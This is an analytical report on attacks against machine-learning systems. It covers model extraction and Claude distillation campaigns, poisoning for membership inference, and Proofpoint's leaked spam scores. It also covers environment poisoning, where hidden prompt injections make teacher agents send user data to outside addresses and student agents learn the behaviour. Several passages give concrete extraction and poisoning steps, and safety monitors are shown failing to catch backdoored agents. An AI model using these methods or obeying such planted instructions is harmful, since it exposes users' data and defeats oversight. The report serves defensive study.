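Tramèr and colleagues studied services that sell predictions and return a confidence score, which is the probability the model gives to its answer. Their simplest attack would work on the toy spam filter. After its one training step, the filter has a weight of 1.07 for "prize", a weight of −0.85 for "meeting" and a constant of 0.07. The attacker knows only that it is this kind of model, called a logistic regression, and that it counts those two words. They can turn any probability p back into a score:

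ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker chooses the word counts x₁ and x₂ and can calculate the left-hand side, so each answer gives a linear equation with three unknowns. Three messages are enough to solve for them.

| Message | Probability returned | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.517 | 0.07 | b = 0.07 |
| "prize" once | 0.758 | 1.14 | w₁ + b = 1.14 |
| "meeting" once | 0.314 | −0.78 | w₂ + b = −0.78 |

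Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives the filter's weights, 1.07 and −0.85.

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, no matter how much data it was trained on. In tests on several two-class datasets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and at most 113, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's live services. On Amazon, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

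BigML offered decision trees, which run an input through a series of questions and don't produce such equations. But a tree's confidence score can show which end point an input reached. The researchers changed one feature at a time, noted when the score changed, and used the results to reconstruct the questions. Copying two of these trees took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

### Why deep networks are harder to copy

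A neural network has nonlinear steps between its layers, so its answers don't give linear equations. The attacker has to search for parameters that reproduce the answers, much as in training, and may find only a rough match. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,225 parameters. With one query per parameter, the copy agreed with the original on 98.7 percent of test inputs, and with five it agreed on 99.96 percent. At five queries per parameter, a network with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, and the search might still fail.

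An attacker also can't learn everything about a network's parameters from its outputs. If two units in the same layer swap places along with all their connections, the list of parameters changes but the outputs stay the same. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model with the same outputs can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

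Later researchers copied somewhat deeper networks almost perfectly, but only networks built from one simple kind of unit. Their attacks change an input slightly and measure how the output changes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these attacks don't work on commercial language models. The input is a series of whole tokens, which can't be changed slightly. The models are also far larger, contain components that the attacks can't handle, and give outputs of limited precision.

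### Recovering one layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore began at the output end of the model. A language model's last layer takes a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden state

The number h is the model's width, which is much smaller than its vocabulary size. LLaMA 7B, whose parameters are public, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

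If the width were only 2, every list of logits would be a mixture of the same two lists, so the attacker could write any response as a combination of two independent ones. With a width of 2,048, the attacker needs 2,048 independent responses. The attacker sends random prompts until every new response is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent responses is the width.

The same calculation also gives the last layer, W, but only up to an unknown h × h matrix G, so the attacker obtains W × G. The attacker can't determine G from the outputs because they would be identical if the hidden state were transformed differently and the last layer reversed that transformation.

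OpenAI's interface did not show the logits. It returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside R, the token that was already most likely. If z is a hidden logit and y is a log-probability that the service returned, then for each of the four tokens

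z(token) − z(R) = y(token) − y(R) − B

Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary gives the complete list of logits, apart from a constant that doesn't matter.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
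| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the work in advance and confirmed all five widths. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, and they deleted the data they had collected from the others. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack was demonstrated on models that OpenAI was selling, but it recovers only a model's last layer. In LLaMA 7B, that layer would contain about 131 million numbers, or roughly 2 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one.

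### Distillation

A company that wants a model as capable as Claude or GPT doesn't need the parameters. It can send the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of prompts and train its own model, the student, on the answers:

loss = −ln P(the teacher's answer | prompt), where P is the student's probability

This is the usual loss for training a language model, with the teacher's answers in place of text written by people. The student's design can be completely different from the teacher's. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the student then learns to write answers that get high grades.

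AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 was about companies that did it with a competitor's model.

Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning behind it, which produced training data for a reasoning model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

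In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest such campaign it knew of, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes attempts to copy Gemini to private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally shows only in summary. Google said it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

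In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models with new methods of evading OpenAI's defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). According to OpenAI, DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and hid where their requests came from (Just Security).

| Accuser | Accused | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
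| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | As above |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | As above |
| Anthropic, June | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Almost 25,000 |
| Google, February | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | Not reported |
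| OpenAI, February | DeepSeek | Not reported | Not reported |

These figures come from the companies that own the models. Anthropic said it had linked the traffic to particular developers through internet addresses, payment methods and details that matched the public profiles of staff, but its post only summarizes this evidence and does not include the records. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) gives some independent support for the broader claim. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

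### The September advisory and China's reply

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies alleged that the Chinese government probably knew, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

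Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek collected data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and the original R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the data for later versions, in which case the accusation could still be true even though the dates are wrong.

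China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory. It called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, Reuters reported. Beijing also made a counter-accusation that month, reported in AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

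People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic said that China's advances depend on it "in significant part". US officials accused Moonshot of copying American technology for its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers had responded by pointing to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. The September advisory repeated the accusation and named Claude Fable 5 as a source, but gave no figure for the amount of data.

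Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 11 trillion a very large model needs for pretraining, by the estimate mentioned earlier, so the developers must have obtained most of their pretraining data elsewhere. But fine-tuning uses far less data, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning or computer code could improve a model a lot at that stage. A convincing estimate of how much the American models' outputs helped would require training the same model with and without them, and nobody has published such a comparison for any of the accused companies' models.

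The White House has also played down what distillation can achieve. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities of American models but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the copies' abilities may not last as companies get better at stopping distillation. His account fits better with distillation being a useful shortcut than with it being the core of a company's strategy.

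### Whether paid queries can be an attack

To judge whether querying a model is an attack, it is more useful to ask whether the queries reveal something the provider withheld than whether the customer paid or broke the terms of service. Tramèr and colleagues recovered models with queries that any customer could buy, so paid access isn't necessarily harmless. Breaking the terms doesn't by itself make querying an attack on machine learning, because a provider can prohibit almost anything in them.

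Recovering parameters clearly exposes information the provider withheld, and so does getting Gemini to write out reasoning that Google shows only in summary. Training on ordinary answers is different, because the provider sold those answers to be read. Training on them without permission is closer to a breach of contract, and opening thousands of accounts under false names is ordinary fraud. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

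The counterargument is that millions of answers together convey the abilities the developer spent heavily to create, even though no single answer does. Google's group uses "model extraction" and "distillation attack" interchangeably and calls them a form of intellectual property theft. But it also says that such attacks do not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services, which is hard to reconcile with NIST's decision to classify model extraction under privacy.

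A count of attacks should therefore list distillation separately from parameter recovery. If the accusations are accurate, distillation is "realized" on MITRE's scale, because companies used it for commercial gain. Parameter recovery from commercial language models is still only "demonstrated".

### Defenses and their cost to honest users

The most direct defense is to reveal less. If a service returns only labels, an attack can need up to 100 times as many queries, although Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99 percent of inputs. But honest customers then lose the scores too, which a bank might use to decide which suspicious payments a person should check first. Rounded scores are more useful to customers than labels alone, but they protect the model less. If the toy filter returned whole percentages, the three queries would still give weights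 of 1.07 and −0.88 and a constant of 0.08.

Carlini and colleagues suggested defending against the last-layer attack by removing the option to add a bias, which some customers use to control a model's wording. A milder defence is to stop customers from combining the bias with log-probabilities in one request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Neither change hinders distillation, which needs only ordinary answers.

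Query limits have to be very strict to stop a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba lasted 45 days, so its 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might send. With a limit of ten a day, the operators would have needed about 64,000 accounts to maintain the same volume, but the limit would also have restricted every honest customer to ten exchanges a day.

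Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. This requires the company to monitor its customers' requests closely. US agencies want providers to share what they find with each other. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and startups, because people trying to copy its models often posed as them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both query limits and detection.

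The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. Google says it has defenses that can make a student model perform worse. Altering answers could harm wrongly suspected customers more than the other measures do, because a customer whose account is blocked knows about it and can complain, but may never notice slightly worse answers.

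## Attacks that link training and deployment

Besides selling a stolen copy of a model or relying on its answers, an attacker can use it as a surrogate for preparing evasion attacks. Attackers can also combine other attacks in sequence, and some of these sequences involve a model's training data.

### From exposed scores to an evasive email

The attack on Proofpoint's mail filter, mentioned earlier, began with leaked scores from its spam model. The software wrote them into each message's headers, the technical lines that email programs usually hide. Outsiders could see them when a customer's mail server bounced a message sent to a nonexistent address. The case record in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists the steps.

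| Step | What the researchers did | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noticed the scores in the headers | One scanned message |
| 2 | Sent many emails and collected their scores | Ability to send mail and see the returned headers |
| 3 | Trained a neural network to predict the score from a message's words | None |
| 4 | Searched this copy for words that raised or lowered the score | None |
| 5 | Wrote malicious emails that the real system scored as safer | Ability to send mail |

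The scores ran from about 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. A score in that range can carry almost ten bits of information, while a verdict of "blocked" or "delivered" carries at most one, so the leak made copying much easier. The copy could be a poor spam filter as long as the same words mattered in both, so that an email written to get past one would also get past the other.

MITRE grades this kind of copying as demonstrated. It also infers from the better scores that the emails bypassed Proofpoint's system, but the company disputes this. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes the score as an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a second engine that adapted its scoring to each recipient. Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw,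 but MITRE's record gives no count of malicious emails that reached an inbox. The attack therefore worked against one component, but its effect on the whole product is uncertain.

A 2021 exercise at the security company Kaspersky gives better evidence that a copy can help an attacker evade detection. Researchers there attacked one of the company's malware detectors without looking inside the model. They reverse-engineered the software on the user's computer to learn which features it sent to the detector, labeled a collection of files with the detector's verdicts, and trained a copy on those labeled files. They then altered malware to fool the copy, and most of the altered files also evaded the real detector.

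### Planted records that expose other people's

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning can make a model leak information about records the attacker never touched. Suppose an attacker can add records to the HIV clinic's training data and wants to know whether Daniel's record is in it. The attacker needs Daniel's real record, if it is there, to change the model's answer as much as possible. Adding correct copies of his record would not help, because the model would then memorize his details whether or not he was a patient.

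This is easiest with a classifier that finds the three most similar training records and takes a majority vote. Suppose Daniel keeps his appointments, so his record is labeled "attends". The attacker plants two exact copies, one labeled "attends" and one "misses", and a slightly altered copy labeled "misses". If Daniel's real record is in the data, it and the two exact copies are the closest matches, and "attends" wins by two votes to one. If his record isn't in the data, the altered copy becomes the third match and "misses" wins. As long as no other patient's record is closer, one query reveals whether Daniel was a patient.

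With a neural network, the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker obtains Daniel's record, or one very like it, with its correct label.
2. They add several copies with the same wrong label. This requires a single chance to contribute training data.
3. The clinic trains the model as usual, with no further involvement from the attacker.
4. The attacker queries the model and checks its confidence in the correct label.

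The mislabeled copies train the network to get Daniel's record wrong. If his real record is also in the data, it counteracts the copies, and the difference is easy to detect. In one test with a photograph of a ship, the network's confidence in "ship" was at least 99.98 percent whether or not the photograph was in the training data. After the researchers planted 16 mislabeled copies, that confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 percent with the original photograph in the data and no more than 2.4 percent without it.

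The table shows the share of correct identifications at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Except where noted, the attacks tested membership in the CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Attack | Poison | Found without poison | Found with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA on randomly chosen photographs | 8 copies each | 7% | 59% |
| LiRA on the 5% of photographs that were hardest to attack | 4 copies each | 0.1% | 43% |
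| Simple confidence threshold, without shadow models | 16 copies each | 0.1% | 43% |
| Inferring gender from demographic records | 16 copies each | 1% | 30% |
| LiRA on all of another party's photographs | Half of all training data | 9% | 16% |

Ordinary records had been the safest, but they lost the most protection. If the rates for randomly chosen photographs applied to the clinic, and the attacker initially thought there was a 1 percent chance that Daniel was a patient, a positive result would raise that estimate to 41 percent without poisoning and 86 percent with it.

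The attacker has to choose targets in advance, because planting eight copies for each of the city's 100,000 residents would add 800,000 records to a dataset of 1,000. The researchers also did not try to hide the poison, and a check for duplicates could easily find eight identical records with the same wrong label.

Few strangers can add records to a hospital's data, but a partner might be able to. Tramèr and colleagues consider two hospitals that train a model together, with encryption hiding each hospital's records from the other. The encryption can't stop a dishonest hospital from contributing mislabeled records, as in the last row of the table.

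### Tests on language models

Tramèr and colleagues also hid random six-digit numbers in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker knew the words before each number and planted 64 copies of them, each followed by zeros. This trained the model to predict zeros there, so the real number stood out more. When the attacker could also choose the words before the secret, the median number of guesses to find it fell from 9,018 to 230. It is a strong assumption that the attacker can choose those words, because the attacker might have to supply the form in which the victim types the secret. The attacker also had to score all million possible numbers with the model before making the first guess.

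In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) planted harmless-looking sentences that taught language models to reveal personal information such as credit card numbers. The attack succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, and sometimes as often as 50 percent.

An attacker can also poison the model before the victim's data reaches it. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), the attacker tampers with a pretrained model so that it leaks more about the private data a victim later uses to fine-tune it. The attack was weaker when the victim used LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) describes an attack of this kind that needs only query access to the fine-tuned model.

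Poisoning can also hide whether an example was in the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can make existing membership tests perform well below chance. A membership test is therefore weak evidence if someone with an interest in the result could have altered the training data.

### From a web page to a trained agent

Developers often train a small student agent on traces, which are recordings of what a larger teacher agent saw and did. The teacher may collect these traces on websites that strangers can edit. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could corrupt the student by editing such websites, a method they called environment poisoning.

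| Step | What happens | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output | Control of the page or tool |
| 2 | The teacher reads them and sends user information to an outside address | None |
| 3 | The developer trains the student on the recording | None |
| 4 | The student sees the same text in use and does the same | Control of something the student reads |

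Hu and colleagues note that attacks on later training stages usually assume access that ordinary web users lack. Environment poisoning does not require that access if the developer collects traces on the open web.

The researchers tested the attack on customer service tasks for an online shop and on general web browsing. For the shop, they put the instructions in the output of a tool that appeared to log compliance information. For browsing, they hid the instructions in web pages that a 70-billion-parameter model explored. Other copies of the model then inferred the goal of each recording and discarded the poor ones, so the poisoned examples had to pass both checks.

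| Test | Training examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success before training | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 54,000 | 1,242 (2.3%) | 41% | 91.65% |

Training also raised the students' task success from 22.6 to 43.8 percent in the shop and from 0.6 to 16.3 percent on the web. A developer who checked only this measure would see an improvement.

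In these tests, the trigger was the prompt injection itself. The students became more likely to obey an instruction they had sometimes obeyed before training, which is less alarming than learning to leak data when they see a harmless-looking phrase. Some of the increase may also have come from the students becoming more competent, because the untrained web agent could hardly complete any task. A student trained on clean traces and tested with the same injection would have been a better comparison.

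The researchers did teach students to respond to a harmless-looking trigger, but only by altering the training data directly. In the shop, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave the attack a 1 percent success rate, and 100 raised it to 97 percent. After further training on clean data, such backdoors still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on airline customer service tasks and 100 percent of the time on web tasks. However, the models in that test had first been trained on very heavily poisoned data, with poisoning rates of 50 and 25 percent.

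All the experiments used simulated environments, so environment poisoning is feasible but has not been demonstrated on a working product. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends the idea to coding agents that rewrite themselves to do better on test tasks. Poisoned tasks led the agents to adopt a vulnerability, which could persist through later rewrites unless the defender already understood the poison well. The test sets contained only poisoned tasks, so it is unclear whether a small number of them among many clean tasks would have the same effect.

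### The defenses that failed

Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over the traces to look for poisoned examples. On the web data, two models found none, one found 6.6 percent, and AprielGuard found 69.3 percent with no false alarms. On the shop data, the highest detection rate was 20.8 percent, but the model that achieved it also flagged half of the clean examples, largely because customer service conversations normally contain addresses and card numbers.

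AprielGuard would have left more than 370 poisoned web examples in the training data. The researchers argue that this is enough for the attack to work, since direct poisoning began to work at 225. That is plausible, but the attack only began to have some effect at 225, and they did not train a student on the filtered data. Two safety models that checked the students' actions during use also failed to stop the attack.

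GPT-5 mini, a more capable judge, did better in a related test on models that already contained a backdoor. On web tasks, it caught every malicious action and raised no false alarms. But on airline customer service tasks, it caught no malicious actions and flagged 89 percent of harmless cases. Sending data to an outside address can be part of a legitimate task, so the judge needs the user's request and the agent's earlier actions to tell whether the action is malicious.

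### Whether the three families still fit

The terms evasion, poisoning and privacy are still useful for naming individual steps, but they describe a whole attack poorly. In the Agentland experiments, prompt injection makes the teacher misbehave, its recordings poison the student's training data, and the student then leaks private information. The teacher's visit to the web page is deployment for the teacher and data collection for the student, so an analyst must specify the model before saying whether the attack happens in training or deployment.

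*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists environment poisoning as a training-time attack. This correctly describes the effect on the student, but it could mislead a developer into protecting only the stored dataset, even though the attacker only needs access to a web page.

The method and goal of an attack can also belong to different families. Attackers usually poison a model to damage it or change its answers, but in *Truth Serum* they plant records to expose someone else's data. Researchers copied Proofpoint's model for use in evasion, although the copying itself was a privacy violation in NIST's terms. A catalog should therefore record each step, the model it affects and the final harm, but count the whole chain as one attack.

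Grading the steps separately also prevents a real first step from making the entire chain look real.

| Chain | First step alone | Last step alone | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, then evasion | Realized, if the distillation accusations are accurate | Realized by spammers | Demonstrated on individual components |
| Poisoning, then privacy | Realized | Demonstrated by extracting text from commercial models | Feasible |
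| Prompt injection, then training | Realized in the Cline attack | Feasible | Feasible |

None of the real attacks described earlier completed one of these chains. The companies accused of distillation allegedly wanted to build competing products, and the people who poisoned Tay and Gmail's filter were not trying to identify anyone in the training data.

### Where to break the chain

Proofpoint's customers could stop the leak by rejecting mail to nonexistent addresses before it bounced, or by removing the scores from the headers. Proofpoint said removing the scores would not make the filter less effective. An attacker could still try to learn from which messages got through, but would learn much less from each one. Frequent updates to the filter also help, because a copy becomes less accurate as the original changes.

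A defender can counter planted records by limiting how much any one example influences the model. Differential privacy does this even when the dataset contains poison. Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler defense that limits each example's loss. Under this limit, poisoning with more than one planted copy made the attack less effective at low false positive rates. But ordinary membership inference still worked, and the limit did not stop an attacker who supplied half the data.

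A developer training an agent can restrict where the teacher collects its traces, or spread the collection over so many sites that no outsider controls enough of them. If one in 1,000 web examples came from an attacker's page, at most 54 would be poisoned, well below the 225 at which direct poisoning began to work. An attacker who controlled a popular tool could supply far more. The developer can also discard any trace in which the teacher did something its task did not require, although the safety models' results show that this is hard to automate.

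The last chance to stop the attack is when the student tries to send the data. In these experiments, blocking connections to unapproved addresses would have prevented the leak regardless of how the student had learned to cause it. But Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead train the agent to delete files, change permissions or send confidential material through an approved email account, so the developer would have to restrict those actions too.

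## Whether attacks have become more sophisticated

The chains in the previous section are among the most elaborate attacks in the research literature, and there is no public record of a criminal completing one. In the executive summary of NIST's 2025 report, Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the attacks' "sophistication and impacts have been increasing steadily", and that researchers or attackers had shown them to work under real-world conditions. This claim assumes that real attacks occur, that their methods have advanced, and that their impact has grown. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if more companies relied on face recognition, criminals could steal more money using the same masks as before. The summary gives no figures for either trend, so testing the claim requires other evidence.

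### Whether real attacks occur

NIST's phrase "under real-world conditions" is broad enough to cover a researcher's test on a working product as well as a crime. Researchers created some of the best-known examples in the NIST report's introduction, such as the altered stop signs and eyeglass frames.

The premise also holds if it covers only attacks on systems whose owners had not agreed to a test. Spammers had attacked such systems by 2004, as did Tay's users in 2016, the Chinese tax fraudsters in 2018 and the Cline attacker in 2026. The premise was therefore true about two decades before NIST published its report, so it is not evidence of a recent trend.

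### Five measures of sophistication

An attack can be sophisticated in at least five ways. It may require detailed knowledge of the model, use mathematical optimization, be hard to notice, link several stages, or run with little human work. The table applies these measures to some of the real attacks described earlier.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Optimization | Stealth | Stages | Automation |
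|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam with added words, by 2004 | None documented | None documented | Readers could see the odd words | One | Bulk mailing |
| Chinese tax fraud, 2018 | None documented | None documented | Software accepted the faces as live | Several | Software animated the photographs |
| Cline, 2026 | A prompt copied from a public test | None documented | Attacker deleted the traces | Several | The victim's agent ran the code |
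| Distillation, 2026 (alleged) | Ordinary query access | Training a student model | Thousands of fake accounts | Two | Scripts collected the answers |

The newer attacks link more stages and automate more of the work. But there is little evidence that attackers have needed to know more about the models, and only distillation involved much mathematics.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. Methods can become more advanced while the typical attacker becomes less skilled, because a better method is often easier to use. The text that fooled Cylance's antivirus software, for example, was hard to find but easy to reuse. If finding it took an expert 100 hours and 1,000 people then used it, each attack would have needed only six minutes of expert work.

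How much an attacker knows about the model is an especially confusing measure of sophistication. A white-box attack needs more information than a black-box one, but getting the same result without seeing the model is technically harder. An increase in sophistication therefore doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are becoming more expert, and a drop in the skill they need can be worse for defenders.

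### The argument about gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers do not compute gradients. Researchers and company practitioners wrote the paper together after a seminar on machine learning security that summer. They wanted to explain why practitioners remained skeptical of the field after thousands of papers had shown that models were vulnerable.

Their evidence consists of three case studies, prepared with help from large companies, and a review of recent papers from leading conferences. One case study includes the 100 phishing pages described earlier, whose makers used simple methods. Another examines entries in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors. The contestants were not criminals, so the 100 pages are better evidence of what attackers do.

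The strongest later support comes from network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for signs of an attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) traces what an outsider would need to evade one. The attacker has to guess which features the detector uses, and usually can't see its verdicts. Many features also depend on each other. For example, an attacker can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. The attacker has no control over some other features, because the target's replies determine them.

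The researchers also point out a problem with papers that let the attacker query the detector freely. An attacker with that much access could try changes until one worked, without computing gradients.

They looked through papers published since 2022 for attacks that avoid these problems, and discuss three routes that come closest. Each has a catch.

| Route | What the attacker does | Catch |
|---|---|---|
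| Blind changes | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets | The traffic may become easier to detect |
| Side channels | Infers the detector's reaction from response times, processor use and lost packets | The signals are unreliable, and collecting them takes long access to the network |
| Surrogate model | Trains a stand-in on traffic from infected machines | The published version assumes half of the target's training data |

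elShehaby and Matrawy then tested whether ordinary retraining would spoil a gradient attack. They built three detectors and retrained them daily for three days on a public collection of network traffic from 2018. An attacker with full knowledge of the current model lowered the accuracy of all three. When the attacker used gradients that were one day old, every detector was more than 90 percent accurate, even though the retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

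This result is useful because real attackers need time to prepare, and a model may change before they finish. But an attacker who can keep reading the model's parameters can recompute the gradients each day. Frequent retraining also gives a patient attacker more chances to poison the detector, as in the earlier example where the limit of normal traffic moved a little each time. Three days of data from one network aren't enough to tell whether the benefit of retraining would outweigh this risk in practice.

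*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper from May 2026, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. This is weaker support than it looks, because the same two researchers wrote the paper and, for this point, they cite Apruzzese and colleagues instead of reporting a new search for such attackers.

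### Successes that nobody sees

One reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that the most sophisticated attacks are the least likely to be discovered. A company learns about an attack when it fails or causes visible damage. If an altered file gets past a malware detector, for example, the detector logs it as harmless.

Suppose criminals make 100 crude attacks and 20 optimized ones, and victims discover 80 percent of the crude attacks but only 5 percent of the optimized ones. The public record would contain 80 crude attacks and one optimized attack. Optimized attacks would make up about 1 percent of known cases, even though they were 17 percent of all cases.

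The reply is reasonable, but it can't establish that hidden attacks exist, because an empty record would look the same if nobody had tried. Defenders could gather better evidence by auditing a random sample of the decisions their models make, which Raff and colleagues recommend for any system. Careful experts would relabel the sampled inputs and look for signs of manipulation. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen files and found no attacks, they could be about 95 percent confident that attacks made up less than 0.1 percent of the total:

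upper limit ≈ 3 / number of files checked

The limit holds only if the experts recognize every attack in the sample. Even a limit of 0.1 percent would allow for a million attacks in a billion files. But people who now argue about undetected attacks would have a numerical limit on how common they could be.

### When a gradient attack is the easiest route

Attackers avoid using gradients mainly because they rarely have the model and usually have an easier alternative. Neither reason applies when a company distributes its model to the public. Raff and colleagues are generally skeptical of robust models, but consider them one of the only workable defenses in the Cylance case, because home users could buy the antivirus software and take it apart. Google had also published the parameters of Gmail's file classifier.

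The mathematics is not a serious obstacle for attackers who have the model's parameters. elShehaby and Matrawy generated all their gradient attacks with an existing software library. In the Gmail study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, using more computation on each step improved the attack only a little, because the gradient already identified the most useful bytes.

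That study also considers an attacker who does not use gradients and instead tries random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. Both attackers let a program search for a weakness and differ only in how the program chooses its next attempt, so computing gradients is a poor test of sophistication. If the accusations about the distillation campaigns are accurate, the companies did compute gradients, but used them to train their own models.

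The observation by Apruzzese and colleagues still fits the documented cases of evasion. It describes what attackers have found worthwhile so far, and that could change if models become easier to obtain or expert work becomes cheaper.

### Counting cases in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS catalog is the closest thing to a running count of attacks. It listed 15 case studies in October 2021 and 33 in September 2025. Akto, a security company, counted 42 in the November 2025 release, and the total had reportedly reached 57 by mid-2026.

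| Date | Case studies | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 15 | – |
| September 2025 | 33 | 0.4 |
| November 2025 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Mid-2026 (reported) | 57 | About 2 |

The rate of cases in MITRE's catalog rose to about 12 times its earlier level in the fall of 2025, then fell by more than half. A change in how MITRE collected cases is a much more likely explanation than a change in how often attacks happened. In September 2025 MITRE, working with the security company Zenity, added techniques for attacking AI agents. MITRE (2026) also credits its Secure AI project with expanding the catalog's content, improving how the community contributes and speeding up the reporting of new incidents.

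Between September and November 2025, the number of techniques in MITRE's catalog rose from 66 to about 84, an increase of 27 percent. The number of case studies rose by the same percentage, which suggests that MITRE was widening the catalog's scope. MITRE may also add a case years after the attack.

The figures for 2026 are uncertain too. An overview on another website, also titled *MITRE ATLAS*, gives 42 case studies and 84 techniques for version 5.4.0. Akto gives the same totals for November, but the overview also counts 18 new techniques in the first quarter of 2026, so its totals may be out of date.

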